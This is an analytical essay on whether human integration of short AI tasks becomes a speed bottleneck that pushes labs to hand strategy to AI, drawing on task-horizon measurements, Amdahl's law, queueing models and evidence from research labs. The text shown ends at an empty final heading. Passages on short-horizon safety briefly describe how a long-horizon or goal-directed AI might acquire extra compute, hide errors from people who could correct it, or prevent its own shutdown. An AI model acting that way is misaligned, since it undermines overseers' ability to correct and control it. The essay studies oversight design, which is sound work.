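# Human integration of short AI tasks as a speed bottleneck, and the pressure to hand strategy to AI

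## What does it mean for people to join up short pieces of AI work?

One proposal in AI safety for keeping powerful AI systems from doing serious harm is to use them only for bounded pieces of work. People read the results, fit them together and decide what to do next, so the AI never sets the direction. The main objection is that as AI systems get faster, the people combining the results will eventually become the slowest part of the work, and a company or state that also lets AI choose the direction will overtake those that don't. On this view, the arrangement will last only until someone has enough to gain by abandoning it.

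Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the cost of training a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot), and finding a way to do so would take one skilled person 100 working days. The laboratory splits the project into 100 one-day tasks, such as reproducing a published result, writing the code that feeds text to the model, and comparing two training methods at small scale. AI systems do all 100. Each task is short-horizon AI work, meaning a bounded task whose result someone can judge as soon as it is delivered.

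People still have to do the integration, which means reading the results, judging them, combining them and choosing the next tasks. Many of the decisions this involves are tactical, about how to carry out a goal already set, such as whether to rerun the comparison with more data. A few are strategic decisions about goals, priorities or major resources, which shape many later tasks and which nobody can judge quickly. For example, if the first 40 tasks turn up little, somebody has to decide whether to carry on or give the computers to a different project, and it may take a year to find out whether that decision was right.

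Integration would be easy if the 100 tasks were unrelated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since many people could share them out. A real long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The 100-day project is like this, so if it is divided up, somebody still has to handle the connections between the pieces. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces goals also shift during a project, and people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that some work can be divided at all. To write that essay,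 Ngo had to keep an overall impression of another researcher's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and could not see how separate AI services would share such a job.

### How long a piece AI can handle

The usual measure is the task horizon, the length of a task an AI completes unaided, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and looked for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The calculation fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is roughly

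p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b says how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and says nothing directly about how long the AI runs. On the tasks they do complete, METR finds, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

With a horizon of five working days and b set to 1 for simplicity, an AI given the whole 100-day project at once would succeed about 5% of the time. Given a one-day task, it would succeed about 83% of the time. That is a good reason to split the project into one-day tasks, but about 17 of the 100 results would still be wrong, and someone would have to find out which.

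Five days is a fair figure for late 2026, at least on tests. Lee traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though METR's margin of error on the last estimate ran from 5 hours to 66. In November, METR published a harder set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the entire 100-day project would count as a single task in a little under 16 months.

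There are reasons to doubt that date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Work inside a laboratory is also messier than a test. OpenAI's own figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), put its agents' success at 35% on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same company's data as showing 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a thirty-third of what the benchmark trend implies. So agents do often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but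 a laboratory that tried the 100-task project today should probably expect many more than 17 bad results. Even so, the tasks that count as short keep getting longer.

### Why a short horizon looks safer

Worries about AI planning start from consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their predicted results. A chess program does this harmlessly. The danger depends on how far ahead the results count. Suppose the AI that has to compare two training methods by this evening chooses its actions only by their effect on this evening's report. Acquiring extra computers or hiding an error that will surface next month would help little with the report. Both might help a system working towards a result five years away, as might preventing people from switching it off in year two.

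Short tasks are also easier to check. People can read a report the same day and use their verdict to correct the system, whereas checking a five-year plan by its results takes five years. Ease of checking also affects what AI is good at. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method is harder to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

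An AI limited to day-long tasks can still do harm, since an AI agent can break into a computer in an afternoon. Good daily scores also do not prove that a system's reasoning stops at the end of the day. The task horizon (how long a task takes) is different from the planning horizon (how far ahead the AI plans). A week of programming is a long task, but someone can test the program once it is finished, so longer tasks do not in themselves require an AI that plans for the distant future.

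### Two designs that leave direction to people

Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He worked out one version of the idea years before AI agents were much use. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a website that hosted writing about AI alignment, describes an overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, an approval-directed agent like Arthur would make the move it expects Hugh to rate highest, whereas a goal-directed agent would make the move most likely to win.

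The attraction of such a system is that its failures are easier to notice. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody notices, whereas a goal-directed AI given slightly the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Christiano's main doubt was whether developers could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it, for instance in the part that predicts Hugh's ratings.

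However, the decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two parties. Christiano made this point more generally in Arbital's *Act based agents*, which uses that name for any AI that serves its user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano wrote that such systems "only have as much foresight as the user", and that this is in some sense why they are robust. They can act wisely only if the user is wise and roughly the AI's intellectual peer. Christiano thought this condition was less demanding than it sounds, because users could get help from other AI systems and needed only to be close to the AI's level. On this account, it would be fine for a person to take a few days over a decision that an AI could make in seconds.

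The speed objection rests on this gap between a few days and a few seconds. Approval-direction has a partial answer, because Hugh does not rate every action. Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once, and Christiano would have Arthur stop to consult the real Hugh only occasionally, when the stakes are high. But the more the system relies on predictions of Hugh's judgement, the less Hugh himself decides. Christiano also meant human involvement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. The condition that users stay near-peers may fail before then. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within a year developers would have AI much better than people at almost everything.

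Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arrives at a similar division of labour from an engineering perspective. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, rather than the single superhuman agent that most earlier writing had pictured. Each service does a bounded job and then stops, as a translation system does. Some services develop others, so the technology can improve itself quickly without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing a goal in the world. Drexler expects development to weed out activity unrelated to the task, because it wastes effort. In biomedical research, one of Drexler's examples, separate systems would develop techniques, run experiments and model biology, while patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures would keep the oversight that the law already gives them.

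Drexler distinguishes three roles people might have. Participation means acting inside the work loop, where a person can delay the work. Guidance means setting the objectives and assessing the results, and monitoring means watching in order to intervene. In this model AI can do much of the joining, including project management, so Drexler reserves only part of integration for human authority. In the training-cost project, AI could pick the next comparison to run, while people would set the target of halving the cost and make the decision after task 40. Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

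### The argument, step by step

The speed objection applies to both designs. Laid out in order, it runs like this.

1. Useful AI can be limited to short-horizon work.
2. Somebody must join the results before they amount to anything larger.
3. AI gets faster at its tasks, and people get little or no faster at joining.
4. Joining therefore comes to take up most of the time.
5. Rivals who let AI do the joining as well are faster.
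6. Speed decides who wins.
7. So strategy passes to AI.

The first step is the proposal, which the objection grants for the sake of argument. Step 4 is close to arithmetic, since a project takes the AI's working time plus the joining time, and only the working time shrinks. Joining becomes a serial bottleneck, meaning a step that others must wait for, so speeding up everything else stops helping. This happens only where the work has to wait. A laboratory that can start task 12 before anyone has read the result of task 11 loses much less time.

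Step 5 is not enough to establish step 7. Handing over strategy has to mean giving AI the authority to make strategic decisions, not just asking it for options. A laboratory could give AI every tactical part of joining the tasks, become nearly as fast as its least cautious rival, and still leave the decision after task 40 to its director. Step 7 also requires that the director's decisions delay the work, and Drexler thinks strategy seldom has to move that fast. Ngo reaches the same conclusion without relying on speed, arguing that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, there is no reason to have the chief executive.

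Longer task horizons complicate this because they reduce how much joining people have to do. Splitting the project into 25-day tasks instead of one-day tasks leaves people with four results to read instead of 100, which eases the bottleneck a great deal even though nobody has agreed to hand anything over. But the decision about whether to continue after day 40 now falls in the middle of the second task, when only the AI is there to make it.

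## When do people become the slowest part of AI-assisted research?

How long a project takes depends on four numbers. Let W be the days a skilled person would need for the whole project, s how many times faster than that person the AI works, h the length in days of each piece the AI receives, and c the time a person spends joining each result to the rest. The task horizon limits how large h can be. There are W/h pieces, so if nothing overlaps and every result is right, the project takes this many days:

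T = W/s + (W/h)c

Suppose the 100-day project to cut training costs is split into one-day pieces. If the AI is 50 times as fast as a person, and a person needs a quarter of a working day to join each piece to the rest (both are round figures for illustration), the AI's work takes 2 days and the joining takes 25, or 27 in total. The AI finishes each piece in about ten minutes, then waits two hours while someone deals with the result. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the joining would still take 25 days.

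People become the slower part once s exceeds h/c, which is 4 here, so AI doesn't have to be extremely fast for this to happen. At 5 times a person's speed, which is in line with what METR found, the AI would need 20 days and people would need 25 for the joining. The ratio h/c is also the most that AI can speed up the project compared with one skilled person working alone. Project size doesn't change this limit, because W cancels out.

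### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, about computers with many processors. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and however large s gets, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating candidate designs takes a fifth of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and the ceiling is 1.25.

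In the training-cost project, AI working at human speed would take 100 days, plus 25 for the joining. So f is 100/125, or 0.8, and the ceiling is 5. (It was 4 above because a person working alone has no results to hand over, and so starts from 100 days instead of 125.)

Amdahl's law assumes that having plenty of one kind of work never makes up for a shortage of another. Sometimes it does. A director who can't decide between two training methods could have AI try both, which costs computing time but spares the director some thought. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more flexible formula. Let x be the share of research spending that goes on tasks machines do, and suppose the machines become λ times more productive. Progress per dollar then rises by

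(1 − (1 − λ^−b)x)^(−1/b)

where b, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the bottlenecks are. Setting b to 1 gives Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. If machines account for a third of spending, infinitely productive machines would make progress 1.5 times faster with b at 1, and 2.25 times faster with b at ½. The gap widens as the machines' share grows. At 80% of spending the two ceilings are 5 and 25, so an estimate of how far people hold research back depends a good deal on a number that nobody has pinned down.

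A very large speedup requires machines to improve and to take on more tasks. Suppose b is ½ and machines initially do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. Jones calculates that if machines took over every remaining task but were no more productive than the existing ones, progress would also be only 2.25 times faster. Infinitely capable AI would make progress 4 times faster if it also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and 225 times faster if it took over 90% of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes a similar limit for whole economies. In its model, even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

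### Longer pieces and fewer joins

Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers have been able to invert a matrix almost instantly for decades, but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Longer AI tasks save so much time because the AI makes some of those choices.

If h rises from 1 day to 10, the training-cost project needs 10 joins instead of 100. It takes 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 days instead of 27, which is six times faster. Doubling the AI's speed from 50 to 100 would have saved only one day. People still take as long to do each join, but they now choose the next step 10 times instead of 100, and the AI makes the other 90 choices. Most of those are presumably tactical, such as whether to rerun a comparison, but the laboratory gets its extra speed by making fewer decisions itself.

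The calculation also assumes that a ten-day result takes no longer to read than a one-day result, which is doubtful. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that the effort of checking is proportional to the amount there is to check. If so, each of the ten joins takes two and a half days and the total is back at 27. In Liang's model, a person's effort is a fixed multiple of the size of the task. Better AI lowers the multiple, but effort still grows with the task until AI can do the whole task without human input, when it drops to zero. Liang calls this sharp drop the prediction most likely to be wrong, since AI that learned during a task might need less and less guidance.

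How quickly c grows with h probably depends on the work. A long program with good automatic tests may take little longer to check than a short one, but a proposal for a new research direction has no such tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of checking as the lasting constraint on the whole economy, because the cost of automating work keeps falling while checking still needs human time. People might also choose to spend longer on each join if there are fewer. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models workers who spend the time that automation frees on their remaining tasks.

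Mistakes are a further complication. The formula above counts every result as right, which is far from true today. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the whole run again. The expected human time is

(time for one check) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

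where each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right. A longer run needs fewer checks but fails more often.

With the five-day task horizon from the earlier example, AI gets a one-day piece right about 83% of the time. Checking after every piece would then take people about 30 days over the whole project. Checking after every five pieces would take about 13 days, even though only 39% of runs succeed. Checking after every ten would take 16 days, because five out of six runs of that length fail. People's time would fall to the 2.5 days in the simple version only if the AI almost never made a mistake. At 99% reliability per piece, checking after every ten would take about 2.8 days.

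Demirer and colleagues also show that a firm may give AI a step that people do better. In their example, a job has three steps. The middle step takes a person 6 units of time but would take about 12 with AI, because the AI usually fails and somebody has to check each attempt. AI nearly always gets the first step right, but that step takes 25 units to do by hand or to check. If a person does the middle step, somebody must spend those 25 units first, and the whole job takes 35.4 units. The job is fastest, at 15.6 units, when AI runs all three steps and a person checks only the final result.

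This matters for the speed objection because decisions can pass to AI without anyone believing that AI makes them well. But the model relies on the final check to reveal any failure along the way. That is reasonable for a tactical decision, such as how much data to use in a comparison. It is much less reasonable for the decision after task 40 about whether to continue, because the final report could be flawless even if a different project would have been better.

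### When experiments take longer than people

Thinking faster can't speed up some research. Suppose the training-cost project also needs 30 days of experiments that can't be shortened, such as training runs on a fixed number of computers. All figures below are in days.

| Version of the project | AI's work | Joining | Total | Total with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day pieces | 2 | 25 | 27 | 57 |
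| One-day pieces, infinitely fast AI | 0 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Ten-day pieces | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| No joining by people | 2 | 0 | 2 | 32 |

Moving to ten-day pieces makes the project only about 1.65 times faster when the experiments are included, compared with six times faster when they are left out. A laboratory that already uses ten-day pieces would save just 2.5 of its 34.5 days by removing people altogether.

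Even this may overstate the delay that people cause, since the table assumes that nobody reads anything while an experiment is running. If all 25 days of joining could fit inside the 30 days of experiments, the first version would take 32 days, the same as with no people. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that elapsed time in real projects depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. People slow a project down only when their work is on that path. Similarly, AI finishing early doesn't shorten the project if its result then waits for the next free slot on a testing tool.

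Researchers disagree about what limits the speed of AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible limits. Human labour could be one if AI can do only some parts of research, for instance because it lacks "taste". Others are data and computing power, which laboratories need to run experiments, train models and run the AI researchers.

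Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They used figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when it can't replace it at all. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, but roughly zero when they measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether progress needs experiments at that scale. The data can't settle this, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

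*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers might get round a shortage of computing power by learning more from small experiments, designing experiments that need less of it, and finding improvements that don't need experiments. The AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 50 times more working time between experiments, 50 times more staff, all of them world-class, and the same total computing power. The best guess there is that this company would move about 20 times faster. These guesses are all well below the speedup that unlimited thinking would give if nothing else limited progress. They also suggest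 that where experiments are scarce, choosing the right ones may matter more than choosing quickly.

Outside AI research the waits are often longer. A clinical trial still takes years even if AI designs the drug in seconds. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds the months spent on legal agreements between universities and on permission to use protected genetic data, as well as hiring, visas and peer review. Most of these delays come from people doing things other than choosing a strategy, so a rival that let AI set its research direction would still face them. The objection is therefore strongest in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much weaker in drug development or particle physics.

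### Delay and capacity

We have assumed so far that someone is ready to read each result as soon as it arrives. In a laboratory with many projects, results build up while they wait for the same few reviewers. The number of results a reviewer can get through in a day (capacity) is then different from how long each result has to wait (delay).

Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 items a day on average. If 8 arrive each day, an item spends half a day with the reviewer on average, counting both the wait and the reading. If 9.5 arrive, it spends 2 days there, and if 9.9 arrive, 10 days. The average is

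1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

This holds for a single reviewer when items arrive at random and reading times vary at random, with many short and a few long. The reviewer at 9.9 items a day gets through only 4% more work than the one at 9.5, but each item takes five times as long from arrival to completion because work bunches up. A reviewer with plenty of spare time soon clears the backlog from a busy morning, whereas one who is occupied 99% of the time may take weeks. Once 10 or more items arrive each day, the queue never settles. At 12 a day, the reviewer falls two items further behind every day.

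*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version of this model to show how AI could shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In its example, a task takes a person about an hour by hand. With AI, a person needs only half an hour to check the result, but 15% of the time an error slips through and later needs a long repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary much more, which tends to lengthen waits. With one task arriving every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

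They also find that busy reviewers have good reason to check less, because every minute they spend on one item delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue. The reviewer then does best by checking only drafts with at least a 33% chance of containing an error, up from 11%. A laboratory in this position may still have a person approve every result, but that person will approve more of them without checking. For a safety proposal that depends on people judging the results, this might be worse than the delay.

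Adding reviewers fixes a shortage of capacity. If two people shared the queue, items that took 10 days at 9.9 arrivals a day would take a little over an hour. Running projects in parallel also helps. The training-cost project, in one-day pieces and without the experiments, keeps the AI busy for only 2 of its 27 days, so a laboratory could run 13 such projects at once, each with its own person joining the results, and keep the AI busy almost all the time. It would finish a project about every two days. Each project would still take 27 days, so the laboratory could still lose to a rival that needs only one result and gets it first.

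Extra reviewers can cut the time results spend waiting, but they can't review results in parallel when each step depends on the one before. If 100 results have to be reviewed in sequence and each spends half a day on a reviewer's desk, the reviews take 50 days. With unlimited reviewers they would still take 10, because each result takes a tenth of a day to read and the AI has to use the verdict on one before anyone can start on the next. Dividing the judgement among more people also adds work, since they have to agree with one another. In one of Liang's illustrations, AI that multiplies each person's output by ten cuts the ideal team from 100 people to about 18, because each person has to fit their own work with more output from everyone else.

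Liang expects the hardest part of research to be a chain of ideas, each depending on a proper understanding of the last. Adding people or copies of an AI doesn't speed up this chain, but thinking faster does. Liang suggests that an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a researcher could work through a year of such ideas in a few days.

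## What has been measured of where the time goes?

In the training-cost project, people spent 25 of the 27 days joining results, but only because the example assumed that each join took a quarter of a day. For real projects, that time is rarely known. Most of the evidence is less direct: logs from software companies, surveys of scientists, and estimates of how quickly one AI company's models are improving. A slow project supports the speed objection only if AI is waiting for people. People may instead be waiting for AI or doing the work themselves because AI can't, or both may be waiting for an experiment.

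### Finished code waits longer for review

Software companies have some of the best records, because their systems log each step of the work. A programmer who finishes a change submits a merge request, which is a request to add the change to the company's main body of code. A colleague then reviews the change and approves it or sends it back. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed 300 million events, including merge requests, logged from 2021 to March 2026 at more than 700 companies with over 700,000 employees in total. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives their estimates of what changed once a company introduced AI agents for programming.

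| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Merge requests | +23% |
| Time from submitting a request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Planned tasks and features completed | No statistically significant change |

If 23% more requests arrive and each stays open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). This is fairly clear evidence that AI-assisted work is waiting for people.

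Some of the extra time probably goes to repairs, because reviewers now ask for changes on nearly twice the share of requests. The rest looks like waiting, as in the last section's queue, where a small rise in a busy reviewer's load caused a large rise in waiting time. Multiplying the averages gives about 66% more review comments in total. AI agents wrote 23% of all comments by March 2026, so if they wrote none before, people are writing roughly 27% more. There are also 14% more people reviewing, so each writes only about 12% more comments.

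The flat number of completed tasks is harder to interpret. It fits Chen and Stratton's interpretation that review cancels out the gains from faster coding. But the slow part could instead be deciding what to build, since a company that plans the same number of features each quarter would complete about the same number however quickly its programmers worked.

Most decisions in code review are tactical, such as whether a change works, so a company could give them to AI without handing over strategy. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI tool for review, although people still did most of the reviewing. Agents submitted only 10.8% of merge requests, so the queue could get much longer if they submit more and reviewing stays with people.

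### Timing the same work with and without AI

Logs like these don't show whether an individual programmer gains or loses time by using AI, since the time saved writing code may be spent reading what the AI wrote. METR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, described in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

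Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are very old models by now. METR ran a second experiment in late 2025 with some of the same developers and some new ones. The returning developers took about 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most.

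These figures are probably too low even for late 2025. METR thinks the developers and tasks left out of the experiment may have been the ones AI helped most, and is changing the design for that reason. AI agents have also improved a great deal since then. The first trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just finished. This matters because much of the other evidence on where time goes comes from asking people.

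### Scientists have more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence on science. It combines a survey of scientists, 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. The scientists said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

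Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy AI users may be overrepresented.

A growing backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them, but scientists may still be testing them faster than before. It also doesn't show who or what is holding up the tests. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, which means this work holds up both people and AI. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

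Some of the delay is human checking. Hall reports that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves 7 hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. That is a real delay, but much smaller than the one caused by the joining in the training-cost project.

Even this measurement includes some of the time spent on experiments, because checking means different things in different fields. A mathematician might check a result by reading through a proof. In health and the life sciences, where scientists spend the largest share of their saved time on checking, checking often means testing a prediction in a laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that in physical fields the check and the experiment are the same thing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall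 that the experiments scientists can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

In other fields, a computer can do the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove delays in checking results. Its example is theoretical computer science, where researchers can write results in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer verify every step. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. So in these fields, most of the joining left for people is deciding what to work on, which is the kind that matters for the speed objection.

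A laboratory that can run only a few experiments also has to choose which hypotheses to test. Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. The hard part is weighing these criteria against each other, for instance when one experiment is easy but dull and another is expensive and probably won't work. That is a strategic decision, but it need not cause any delay while the equipment is busy.

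### How often scientists step in

How often people respond to AI output is a more direct measure of integration. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise.

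Some scientists probably accepted the other two thirds without checking, but the conversations wouldn't show it if a scientist ran a piece of code on real data, found that it worked and moved on. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that about 45% of scientists said they had to set aside time to review or correct the AI's answers. It also says that an automated tool classified the messages and that, for privacy reasons, nobody read them to check its classifications. The scientists had chosen to join a programme that gave them free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their peers.

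Liao and colleagues also looked at who proposes the research. When exploring directions, scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. AI therefore already has some influence on the direction of academic research, but asking it for options falls short of handing over strategy. Scientists can ignore the suggestions, and reading a list of them takes minutes.

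### Papers waiting for moderators

Once the research is done, other people have to deal with the results. Scientists in many fields post their papers on arXiv, a free website where volunteer moderators look over submissions before they appear. The number of papers it received per month roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. It nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

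Those 40,363 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers. On 1 October arXiv introduced a stricter limit on submissions. According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes it, each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

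Boboris explains that moderators used to rely on how slowly people wrote papers, and only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than everyone else. AI removed that limit. Avasthi objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, which should depend on how much science is being done.

This is a clear case of AI-assisted work waiting for people, and of an institution responding by slowing the work down, but the delay comes after the research. Researchers who have used up their two papers for October can continue their experiments, so the limit delays other people's access to the results more than it delays the researchers. It also applies to everyone who uses the site, whether or not AI chose their research direction. It doesn't affect a company that keeps its results private, as AI companies often do.

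### Inside the AI companies

The speed objection is mostly about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the work is close to pure software and competition is fierce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal estimates that the company's agents went from 23% to 46% success between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

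When an agent fails, a researcher has to finish or redo the job. AI's ability is the limit in that part of the work, and letting AI set the strategy would not help. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

OpenAI's researchers are nevertheless using agents much more. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. People can't read 62% more than they did a month ago, or ten times as much as a colleague, so the heavier users are presumably giving agents longer pieces of work, having AI check other AI's output, or leaving more of it unread. All three reduce the share of the work that people integrate themselves.

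OpenAI also asked researchers what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the staff answer implies that 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without, so agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. The two answers together suggest that losing 30% of a team's computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of its people. Computing power may therefore be scarcer than people at OpenAI, which would mean that researchers and agents both spend time waiting for experiments.

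In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR examined the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff. In the resulting report, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On an index that combines scores from many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before.

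METR is confident that the increase did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better.

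Outsiders must take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

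In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infer from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate was the biggest reason they brought their forecasts forward. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%.

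Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had already become doubtful about using task horizons to predict when AI will take over research. The best models' horizon is now about a working week, but the forecasters explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up the company's existing programmers.

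### What a speedup of 1.7 implies

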